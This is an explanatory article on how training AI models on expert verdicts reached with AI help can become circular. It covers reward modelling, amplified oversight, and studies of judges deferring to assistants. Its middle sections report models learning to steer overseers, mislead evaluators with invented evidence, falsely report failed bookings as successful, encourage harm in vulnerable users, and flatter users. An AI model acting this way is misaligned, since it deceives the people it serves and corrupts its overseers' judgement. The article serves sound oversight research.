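# Circularity in training AI on expert verdicts reached with AI help

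## Which training target is at issue, and why would anyone want it?

Circularity in training on expert verdicts is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It arises when developers train an AI model towards conclusions that human experts reached with the help of an AI system. If the helper is the model in training, or a closely related model, the model in training gains some influence over the standard that determines its rewards. The experts may well reach better conclusions with the help. They may also drift towards whatever the helper tends to suggest, and a record of their votes would look much the same either way.

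The *panel* is the group of experts, and the *verdict* is its conclusion on a question, reached by combining the experts' individual judgements. The *assistant* is the AI system that gives the panel suggestions, evidence, arguments or critiques. The *trained model* is the AI system whose answers are rewarded or corrected using the verdicts. Most of the difficulty arises when the same system is both assistant and trained model.

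### How human judgement trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful or truthful. Developers correct for this with human judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, describes the usual steps. People can write sample answers for the model to imitate, but writing good ones takes more work than rating answers the model has written. A rater labels an answer as good or bad, or picks the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns from these ratings to score any answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model then produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

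A program can often score answers in mathematics or code by checking a proof or running tests, but many questions allow no such check. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe the problem in financial services, where a model rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. The quality of the rewrite depends on regulation and in-house vocabulary, so only a specialist can judge it, usually on a scale rather than as simply right or wrong. Medicine and law raise similar questions. Expert judgement is the best available measure in these cases, and since experts disagree, developers may ask several and combine their answers.

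In a hypothetical case, five specialists must each say "treat" or "wait" about a patient. Nobody knows the right answer, and no later event will reveal it. A specialist who judges alone chooses "wait" 60% of the time. If the five vote independently and the majority decides, the verdict is "wait" about 68% of the time, because a majority vote exaggerates the individuals' existing lean.

A reward model turns such choices into scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fit theirs with the Bradley–Terry formula, a common choice. It gives the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

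P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Votes by individual specialists would put "wait" ahead of "treat" by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Majority verdicts would put it ahead by about 0.77.

Bansal and colleagues use a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model answers the same question several times. The *advantage* of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verdict is "wait", a matching answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and six of eight answers match. Those six have an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two about −1.73, so training moves the model towards "wait", whether or not "wait" is right. If all eight had agreed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the case.

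### Three possible targets

"Train the model on what experts would conclude" can mean several things. On the most literal reading, the target is the *assisted verdict*, which is the decision the five specialists reach when they actually look at the case with an assistant available. Developers reward the model for matching that decision. An *unassisted verdict* is one the panel reaches without the assistant.

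Panels are expensive and training requires many judgements, so developers may instead use a *predicted verdict*, which is a model's forecast of what the panel would have concluded. In most cases, no panel meets. The model may learn from a sample of real verdicts or follow written instructions about what experts look for.

A *hypothetical verdict* is what the panel would conclude after a deliberation that will never take place, for example one with unlimited time, all the evidence and excellent help. It is appealing because fatigue and haste would not affect it. But nobody can observe such a verdict, so a developer who adopts it as the ideal has to train on something else, in practice an assisted verdict or a predicted one.

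Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) worked on an early form of the idea in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They separated fast judgements, which take roughly 30 seconds or less, from slow ones that may involve reasoning, research and discussion, such as a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. They planned to collect a few slow judgements and many fast ones, and to train a model on both to predict the slow ones. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgements on two tasks, making rough numerical estimates and judging the truth of political statements. For the estimates, each person answered within 15 seconds, then could revise the answer during another 60 seconds and again during another 180.

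The dataset's makers found that slow judgements beat fast ones by less than they had expected. They could hardly tell differences between people from noise, which left the algorithms little to exploit. The project is therefore better evidence of what people wanted from prediction than of whether prediction works. No AI assistant took part, but the project was already linked to training. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes an agent that takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgement. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation behind the study, connects the work to iterated amplification, in which a model learns to match a human who puts subquestions to copies of that model.

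### Why give the panel an assistant?

Experts working alone miss errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF is fundamentally limited by how well people can evaluate answers. At OpenAI, they trained "critic" models to point out problems in model-written code, and the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". The critics also reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer.

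Length makes AI output even harder to check. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify even one, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

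Google DeepMind calls its answer *amplified oversight*. Shah and colleagues want a human's feedback on a single answer to be as good as if the human giving it understood all of the AI system's reasons for producing the answer and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". This target is a hypothetical verdict by one person rather than a panel. Since nobody has unlimited ability to reflect, the plan approximates that verdict with assisted ones. In debate, the main example, two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems may come to imitate some parts of the human's judgement as trust in the systems grows, so the plan would then use predicted verdicts too.

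This plan deliberately uses the model being trained as the assistant. The argument is that a system more capable than its overseers will act for reasons they would not see by default, so the system itself is the natural place to look for them. An outside assistant might be more independent, but if it were also weaker, it could miss the flaw that mattered. Shah and colleagues warn that the assistant may give convincing explanations in bad faith, and that judges may over-rely on it, accepting a wrong answer when they would have done better alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave fact-checkers different kinds of help and found that much depends on the form it takes.

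### The loop, arrow by arrow

With the trained model as assistant, the case of the five specialists runs as follows.

1. Assistant → panel. The assistant gives the specialists a summary of the evidence, an argument or a suggested answer.
2. Panel → verdict. Each specialist votes, and the majority decides.
3. Verdict → reward. Developers reward answers that match the verdict, either directly or through a reward model that has learnt from many verdicts.
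4. Reward → trained model. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answer more likely.
5. Trained model → assistant. Developers put the updated model to work as the assistant on the next cases.

Suppose the assistant leans towards "treat", and its help lowers each specialist's chance of choosing "wait" from 60% to 40%. If the votes remain independent, the chance that the verdict is "wait" falls from 68% to 32%. "Treat" now earns more reward on average than "wait", so training pushes the model behind the next assistant towards "treat". The reward is the same whether the first assistant found a clinical trial that the specialists did not know about or only argued a weak case well. The second would be *steering*, which means influencing a verdict other than by giving the panel better grounds for it.

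The fifth arrow depends on which system assists the panel. An unrelated model can influence the panel, but the verdicts do not train it. An earlier version of the trained model also stays fixed while it assists, but its successor may inherit its tendencies in two ways, through their shared origins and through the verdicts. The table shows these possibilities for each of the three targets.

| Target | An unrelated model assists | An earlier version assists | The trained model assists |
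|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted verdict | The panel may pick up an outside system's leanings, but training leaves that system alone | The predecessor's leanings reach the successor through the panel | Each reward changes both the answers and the next round of help |
| Predicted verdict | The forecaster learns from verdicts that an outside system influenced | The forecaster keeps the predecessor's influence alive after developers retire it | The trained model influences the verdicts behind the forecast, and may make the forecast too |
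| Hypothetical verdict | The imagined panel has a fixed outside helper | The imagined panel has a fixed helper from the same family | The imagined panel has a helper that changes as training goes on |

### How near current practice comes

Developers already use several of these arrows, often with an assistant other than the trained model. Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult search engines and frontier language models when deciding which of two answers was better. The rules forbade full reliance on a language model, and the team still counts the result as "human annotation". A language model also drafted the guideline for judging each pair, which annotators then checked and edited, so AI helped with both the guidelines and the verdicts. The team used the human labels to select the best version of the reward model and to guide language models that labelled further data. The process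 ran for eight rounds, and the reward model's mistakes helped determine which pairs came next. The process lacks the arrow from trained model back to assistant, since the reward model did not advise the annotators.

In medicine, experts often review a *rubric*, a checklist for scoring answers, instead of the answers themselves. For *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design 26 criteria for evidence-based reasoning. A language model applied them to 300 sample pieces of reasoning. The procedure then dropped criteria that nearly all samples passed or nearly all failed, and a language model merged overlapping criteria and rewrote those that seldom applied. This left 15 criteria, and a medical expert made the final edits to a list that software had already cut and reworded. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used the rubric to score the trained models' reasoning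 step by step.

Some groups keep AI out of this stage. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, lists two professional benchmarks, PRBench and ProfBench, whose experts wrote their criteria without help from language models. This takes a lot of expert work. The survey reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

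That cost explains the appeal of predicted verdicts. Bansal and colleagues asked specialists to grade only about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, checked the result against grades they had held back, and used a frozen language model to do the scoring during training. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, got its training rewards from a small grader that agreed with doctors' labels less well than GPT-4.1 did. The developers used GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write rubrics from reference answers, as a substitute for scarce expert-written rubrics.

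*Compute as Teacher* (2025) goes further by having the model write a rubric from its own reference answer, then training the model with rewards based on that rubric. On two of the three models tested, this worked about as well as using physicians' rubrics. The method falls outside the loop because there is no panel for the AI to influence, but it also removes the human check that the panel was meant to provide.

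Anthropic has involved its models in writing the standard they are trained on. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts. The constitution also mentions future contributions from "the very model being trained on the document". Claude uses the document to write training data and to rank possible responses, which can help train later versions. Earlier versions therefore advise on the standard and then help apply it, although human authors settle the text and nobody votes on individual cases.

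## How can an assistant steer the verdicts that later reward it?

An assistant can affect a verdict by showing the panel a suggested answer, a summary of the evidence, a list of objections or a rewording of the question. Any of these could move the five specialists from "wait" towards "treat", and most could do so without containing a false statement.

### Five routes to the verdict

The most obvious way for an assistant to steer a verdict is to suggest an answer. If it opens with "treat", the specialists may start from that answer and ask only whether anything rules it out, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers tended to over-rely on an assistant when they saw its judgement together with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Those who saw only search results did not over-rely, but when the assistant was right they did no better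 than unaided fact-checkers, perhaps because they ignored the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback cut their reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%, but the five specialists would get no such feedback.

An assistant can influence the panel without recommending anything, through its selection of evidence. Suppose six trials bear on the case, three favouring "treat" and three favouring "wait", and each trial doubles the odds of the option it favours. A specialist who gives "wait" a 60% chance of being right should still give it 60% after reading all six. If the assistant's summary covers all three trials for "treat" but only one for "wait", the odds of "wait" fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and its chance falls to 27%. This can happen even if every sentence in the summary is true. The calculation assumes that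 the specialist takes the summary as complete, and one who suspected that trials had been left out would move less.

However, training a model to persuade does not necessarily teach it to omit information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small language models trained by reinforcement learning to persuade another model. With training, they included more information and expressed their claims with better calibration, consistent with the theory of how a sender should choose what a receiver observes. They also became more persuasive to models from other families that were not used in the training.

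The wording of the question can also affect the verdict. "Is there any reason to delay?" puts the burden of proof on "wait", while "Is there enough evidence to begin?" puts it on "treat". The assistant may also propose the standard of judgement, such as survival after five years or quality of life, and specialists who agree on every fact may vote differently under each. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of how a question's structure can mislead. One form of help broke a question into sub-questions, filled in those the model was confident about and left the rest to the raters, without showing an overall verdict. On one item, the model's hidden verdict was right, as were all three raters who worked alone, but the sub-questions gave the assisted raters more ways to go wrong. The researchers picked the item for its large effect and had only a few raters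 in each group, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

A critic can also influence the panel through the objections it leaves out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people given model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without help. They took about as many flaws from the critiques as unaided people found in total, so they found only about half that number by themselves, which suggests that they searched less. If so, a flaw the model leaves out is less likely to be found than if people had no critiques.

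An assistant may leave out what it knows about an answer's quality without intending to. Saunders and colleagues had models choose the better of two summaries, either by their overall score for each or by the severity of their critiques. The scores worked better, so the models had some information about quality that their critiques did not express. This gap remained in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques worked better.

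Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticise, so that the critic would have all the answerer's knowledge. This also gives the critic the answerer's blind spots, so it will miss some flaws even if it reports every one it detects. If the model gets a drug interaction wrong when it answers, it will probably make the same mistake when it advises the specialists.

Using a different model may help less than one would hope, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when both models were accurate, or when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision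 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of AI judge and found that their errors remained correlated even with more capable versions.

Shared errors also cancel the benefit of asking several experts. If five experts each err independently in 20% of cases, their majority verdict is wrong in about 6%. If all five instead defer to an assistant that errs in 20% of cases, the majority verdict is wrong in 20%. Such complete deference is an extreme form of the over-reliance that Shah and colleagues warn about.

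### Leakage and learned influence

All five routes can operate without any pressure on the assistant to be influential. For example, if the assistant misreads a trial and the panel accepts the misreading, a model trained on the panel's verdict learns the same mistake. This process, called *leakage*, requires only that the panel sometimes relies on the assistant when it is wrong.

*Learned influence* requires two further conditions. The assistant must be rewarded for its help, and that reward must depend on the verdict the help affected. Training then strengthens whatever behavior raised approval, even if nobody intended this and the model has no plan to influence anyone.

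| How the assistant enters training | Does its help earn reward? | Does that reward depend on the assisted verdict? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model assists | No | – | Leakage |
| The trained model assists, but only its answers earn reward | No | – | Leakage, and changes in the answers may carry over into the help |
| A critic earns reward for finding errors that researchers planted | Yes | No | Leakage |
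| The assistant earns reward when the verdict matches its own answer | Yes | Yes | Leakage and learned influence |

The difference shows in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Let the model produce some help h and, separately, an answer a, and let the reward R be 1 if the answer matches the panel's verdict and 0 otherwise. The change to the model that raises the average reward J fastest is

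∇J = E[R ∇log π(a)] + E[R ∇log π(h)],

where π(a) and π(h) are the model's probabilities of producing that answer and that help, and E is an average over many attempts. The first term changes the answers. The second changes the help, and developers who reward only the answers leave it out.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a panel it has helped partly rewards it for moving the panel toward the answer it already tends to give. Suppose the model answers "treat" 75% of the time and can give two kinds of help. Balanced help leaves the chance of a "wait" verdict at 68%, and slanted help lowers it to 32%. The model's answers then match the verdict 41% of the time after balanced help and 59% after slanted help. If the help earns this reward, training makes slanted help more common. Slanted help changes the match rate by 0.36 × (2q − 1), where q is the model's chance of answering "treat", so a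 model that mostly answered "wait" would get more reward from balanced help.

Even if training doesn't reward an assistant's help, the assistant may still learn to steer verdicts if developers choose between whole models by their results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the random variation from the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Adding an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing models with copies of the best often produced models that did. Developers who try several assistants and keep the one whose panels most often agree with it would be running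 a similar outer process.

Leakage can also grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a common form of RLHF that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the push towards reward. Take a model that starts out answering "treat" half the time, and suppose the assisted verdicts have given "treat" a lead of 0.77 in reward. With β = 1 the model ends up answering "treat" 68% of the time, the same share as in the verdicts. With β = 3 it does so 91% of the time.

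Optimising for a reward makes a mistake less common when the reward favours the right answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They used questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction. Selecting the best-scoring of several responses made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and less common on the others. One cause they suggest is that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Specialists whom an assistant had already persuaded would therefore prefer answers that match what it told them.

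Ordinary checks may miss an assistant's influence on verdicts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses gave no real improvement, but the reward model's scores kept rising. Reversing the 30% of labels that were the closest calls did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%, and close calls are where an assistant could most easily sway a verdict. A test on held-out cases would reveal even less if the same assistant had influenced the verdicts on those cases too.

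Interviewing the specialists afterwards might not reveal the assistant's influence either. Wu also asked 50 online participants to choose between two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and many justified a choice they had not made. Specialists may have firmer views about their own field than these participants had about unfamiliar text.

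### When a model predicts the verdict

When a forecaster predicts a panel's verdict, the assistant can still influence the result through the forecaster's training data, even though no panel meets. Suppose an unassisted panel would choose "wait" 68% of the time, but the assistant had lowered that to 32% in the cases the forecaster learned from. An accurate forecaster will then give "wait" a 32% chance in the next case of the same kind. Switching the assistant off does not change this forecast, and testing the forecaster against more assisted verdicts will not reveal the influence, because the forecasts will match those verdicts.

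When the model that forecasts the panel's verdict is also the assistant advising the panel, it must predict its own advice, which may depend on the forecast. Suppose the assistant tells the panel its forecast f, the chance of a "treat" verdict, and the actual chance then becomes g(f). The forecast is accurate if f = g(f). If any forecast above 50% makes a "treat" verdict 68% likely, and any forecast below 50% makes it 32% likely, then 68% and 32% are both accurate forecasts. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, and neither depends on which option is better for the patient.

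Predictions that change the outcomes they predict can be harmless or even useful. Krueger and colleagues mention collision alarms, whose warnings prove wrong because drivers heed them. They are more concerned about a system that becomes more accurate by making people easier to predict. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks, for example, could do better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A forecaster that advises panels could likewise score well by giving advice that makes their verdicts more uniform.

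### Experiments on training for approval

Two experiments from 2024 gave early evidence that training on approval can teach a model to win approval without being right. Both used models that are small and old by current standards.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare human approval with correctness. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models for scoring this output, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended only on the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that people had made in a pilot study. After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument,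 and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

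Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this result to major bugs. On the question task, the reward model judged arguments without seeing the passage, and the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer, so persuasion was the only reliable way to earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the model became more accurate, and they found no support for the original claim. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original team replied that leaving out the text simulated judges who have no time to check a long document.

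The correction makes the original numbers a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. It also suggests that much depends on whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. That matters for expert panels, because developers would use them mainly on questions where nobody can check the answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a safety-trained model. In repeated rounds, they collected its conversations with simulated users and trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for it. It learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme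 political views.

In one version, this happened even though only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped falsely reporting success and began asking whether the user really wanted to travel, which influences the user more subtly, through framing. The users were language models with instructions about how to react, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic.

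A similar training signal contributed to a failure in a real product in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. User approval therefore affected both the training and the decision to release the model. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

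In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) put a model in a position closer to an assistant's by rewarding it directly for changing a judge's mind. The model played the prosecutor in London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A second model played a juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

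After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, who began at 10%, the average rise in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. False information appeared in nearly every trial with a sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one, so scepticism gave no protection. Logical arguments also went with larger shifts in belief, so the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when the claims stayed the same. At least some of the fabrication therefore looks like error rather than deliberate deceit, which fits the idea that training can select for influence without the model planning it.

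None of these experiments trained an assistant on an expert panel's verdicts. In the experiments by Wen et al. and Williams et al., people or simulated users judged the answers of the model being trained. Wei et al. trained a model to argue one side to a single simulated juror. These results support the claim that when reward depends on approval, training can strengthen whatever wins approval. The same reasoning applies to advice if the advice earns the reward. The size of the effect is much less certain for five specialists who know the subject, have time and can look up a trial the assistant cites.

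The effect may be smaller with such a panel. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant arguing with participants who got no feedback won them over in 81% of disagreements when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. At those rates, a reward for persuasion would still favour true answers to some extent. Persuasion can also be slow to learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic rewarded for convincing a judge model of the correct verdict improved only gradually. But an assistant that talks with the specialists may have an advantage over the answering models in most RLHF, because it can learn what each specialist doubts and which arguments each finds convincing. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotators who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that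 most of them share.

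## How far do judges move towards the assistant that helps them?

Researchers usually measure an assistant's effect on judges by comparing their answers to the same questions with and without its help. If the researchers know the right answers, they can also separate movement towards the truth from movement towards the assistant. The experiments below trained no model on the verdicts, so they cover only the first two steps of the loop, from the assistant to the panel and from the panel to the verdict.

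### Labels that follow the suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a task with no answer key. Annotators read quotes from recorded community conversations and marked the themes that came up. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes such as "family and friends" or "employers". Another 200 quotes came from conversations in Boston about local problems. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

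Some annotators worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with the Boston quotes, and again with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model. The published abstract gives the number of annotators as 350, which fits the design of seven groups of 50, while an earlier preprint gives 410.

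The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the New York annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Working alone | Shown GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority of annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested themes accepted most of them, whereas a majority of those working without its help left most of those themes out. The effect on majority labels was much the same for all three ways of showing the suggestions, so naming AI as the source did little to reduce it. Carelessness does not obviously explain the effect. Annotators spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on a quote with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators also did no worse on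 questions that checked whether they understood the task, and in most groups they felt more confident.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using the *F1 score*, a standard measure of how well one set of labels matches another. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. The score combines them:

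F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose GPT-4 attaches a theme to 20 quotes, unassisted annotators attach it to 10, and 8 quotes get it from both. GPT-4's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.53. If assisted annotators attach the theme to 20 quotes and 18 of them match GPT-4's, its F1 is 0.9, although its labels have not changed.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A developer who rewarded either model for matching the labels would have given it a much higher reward with assisted labels than with unassisted ones, even though its output was the same.

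Some themes moved much further than the average. Unassisted majorities marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for a health decision in only 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions they marked it in 19, and it tied for second. Anyone planning a vaccination campaign from the assisted labels would have reached a different view of what people cared about. For "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model's definition of that theme may differ from people's, in which case the annotators had adopted its definition as well as its labels.

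It is hard to say how much of this movement was a mistake, because annotators agreed only weakly or moderately before they had help, and a suggestion may have pointed some of them to a theme they had overlooked. But the extra agreement is a problem even if some of the new labels were better. Researchers often treat agreement as a sign of reliable labels, and showing everyone the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are right. A developer who checked a panel's verdicts for consensus would therefore take agreement caused by the assistant as evidence that the verdicts were reliable.

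### Questions the model gets wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, all with known answers, such as whether a robot's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The 416 online raters gave 35,613 judgements. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Another group got the partly filled-in sub-questions described above, which came from Google's Gemini. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer served as the verdict.

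| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Sub-questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. Their accuracy on questions the model gets wrong matters most for the training loop, because only a verdict that differs from the model's usual answer can correct the model.

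Suppose Sonnet were in training and these verdicts supplied its reward. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 653 right and 347 wrong. Unassisted panels would give the right answer to 127 of those 347, while panels that had seen Sonnet's candidate answers would do so for only 71, a loss of 56 corrections. The assisted panels would make up for most of that loss with about 48 extra right verdicts on questions Sonnet already answered correctly. Those extra verdicts have some value, because a wrong verdict can train a model out of a right answer. But they cannot teach Sonnet new answers, and they change nothing where all its attempts are already right. This loss is from one round, and later rounds could add to it or undo it.

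The researchers also measured how far errors overlapped, using a correlation that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. On questions kept aside for testing, it was 0.41 between unassisted people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Unassisted people are therefore a better source of corrections than a second model, as the work on correlated errors between models would suggest. Help appears to remove that advantage, because on this measure a panel helped by a model was about as independent of it as another model would be. The accuracy figures for the full set imply that the correlation between the panel's errors and the model's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 with candidate answers, and from about 0.41 to 0.68 with sub-questions.

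Offering alternatives did not help raters much. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one in a dataset about lying models, and 16% in a dataset about which of two replies people preferred. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. Sub-questions often left raters little to judge. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the sub-questions.

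The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is observational. The researchers recruited each group in a separate online study during July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that help was assigned at random, so differences between the groups could account for part of the gap. Their software also at first discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers on one dataset because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers from people working through sub-questions. This made that kind of help look better than it was, and the researchers corrected it before calculating the published results. "The model was wrong" refers to an answer the model gave separately, which was not always the advice that raters saw.

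These reservations make the exact size of the drop uncertain, but two kinds of help from two different models produced drops of similar size. In both cases the raters improved where the model was right, whereas a less capable group of raters would probably do worse on both sets of questions.

The same study contains some of the largest benefits from assistance. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. But on a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

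### More research, more confidence

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, of which only the second gave judges both more time and a chance to check the facts. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each option was, questioned GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. They had no outside sources to check the model against, and typically spent about seven minutes on a question. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. The answer it had given when asked directly was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

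Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. A typical conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So participants could partly tell good answers from bad ones, but on average they still became more confident in the bad ones.

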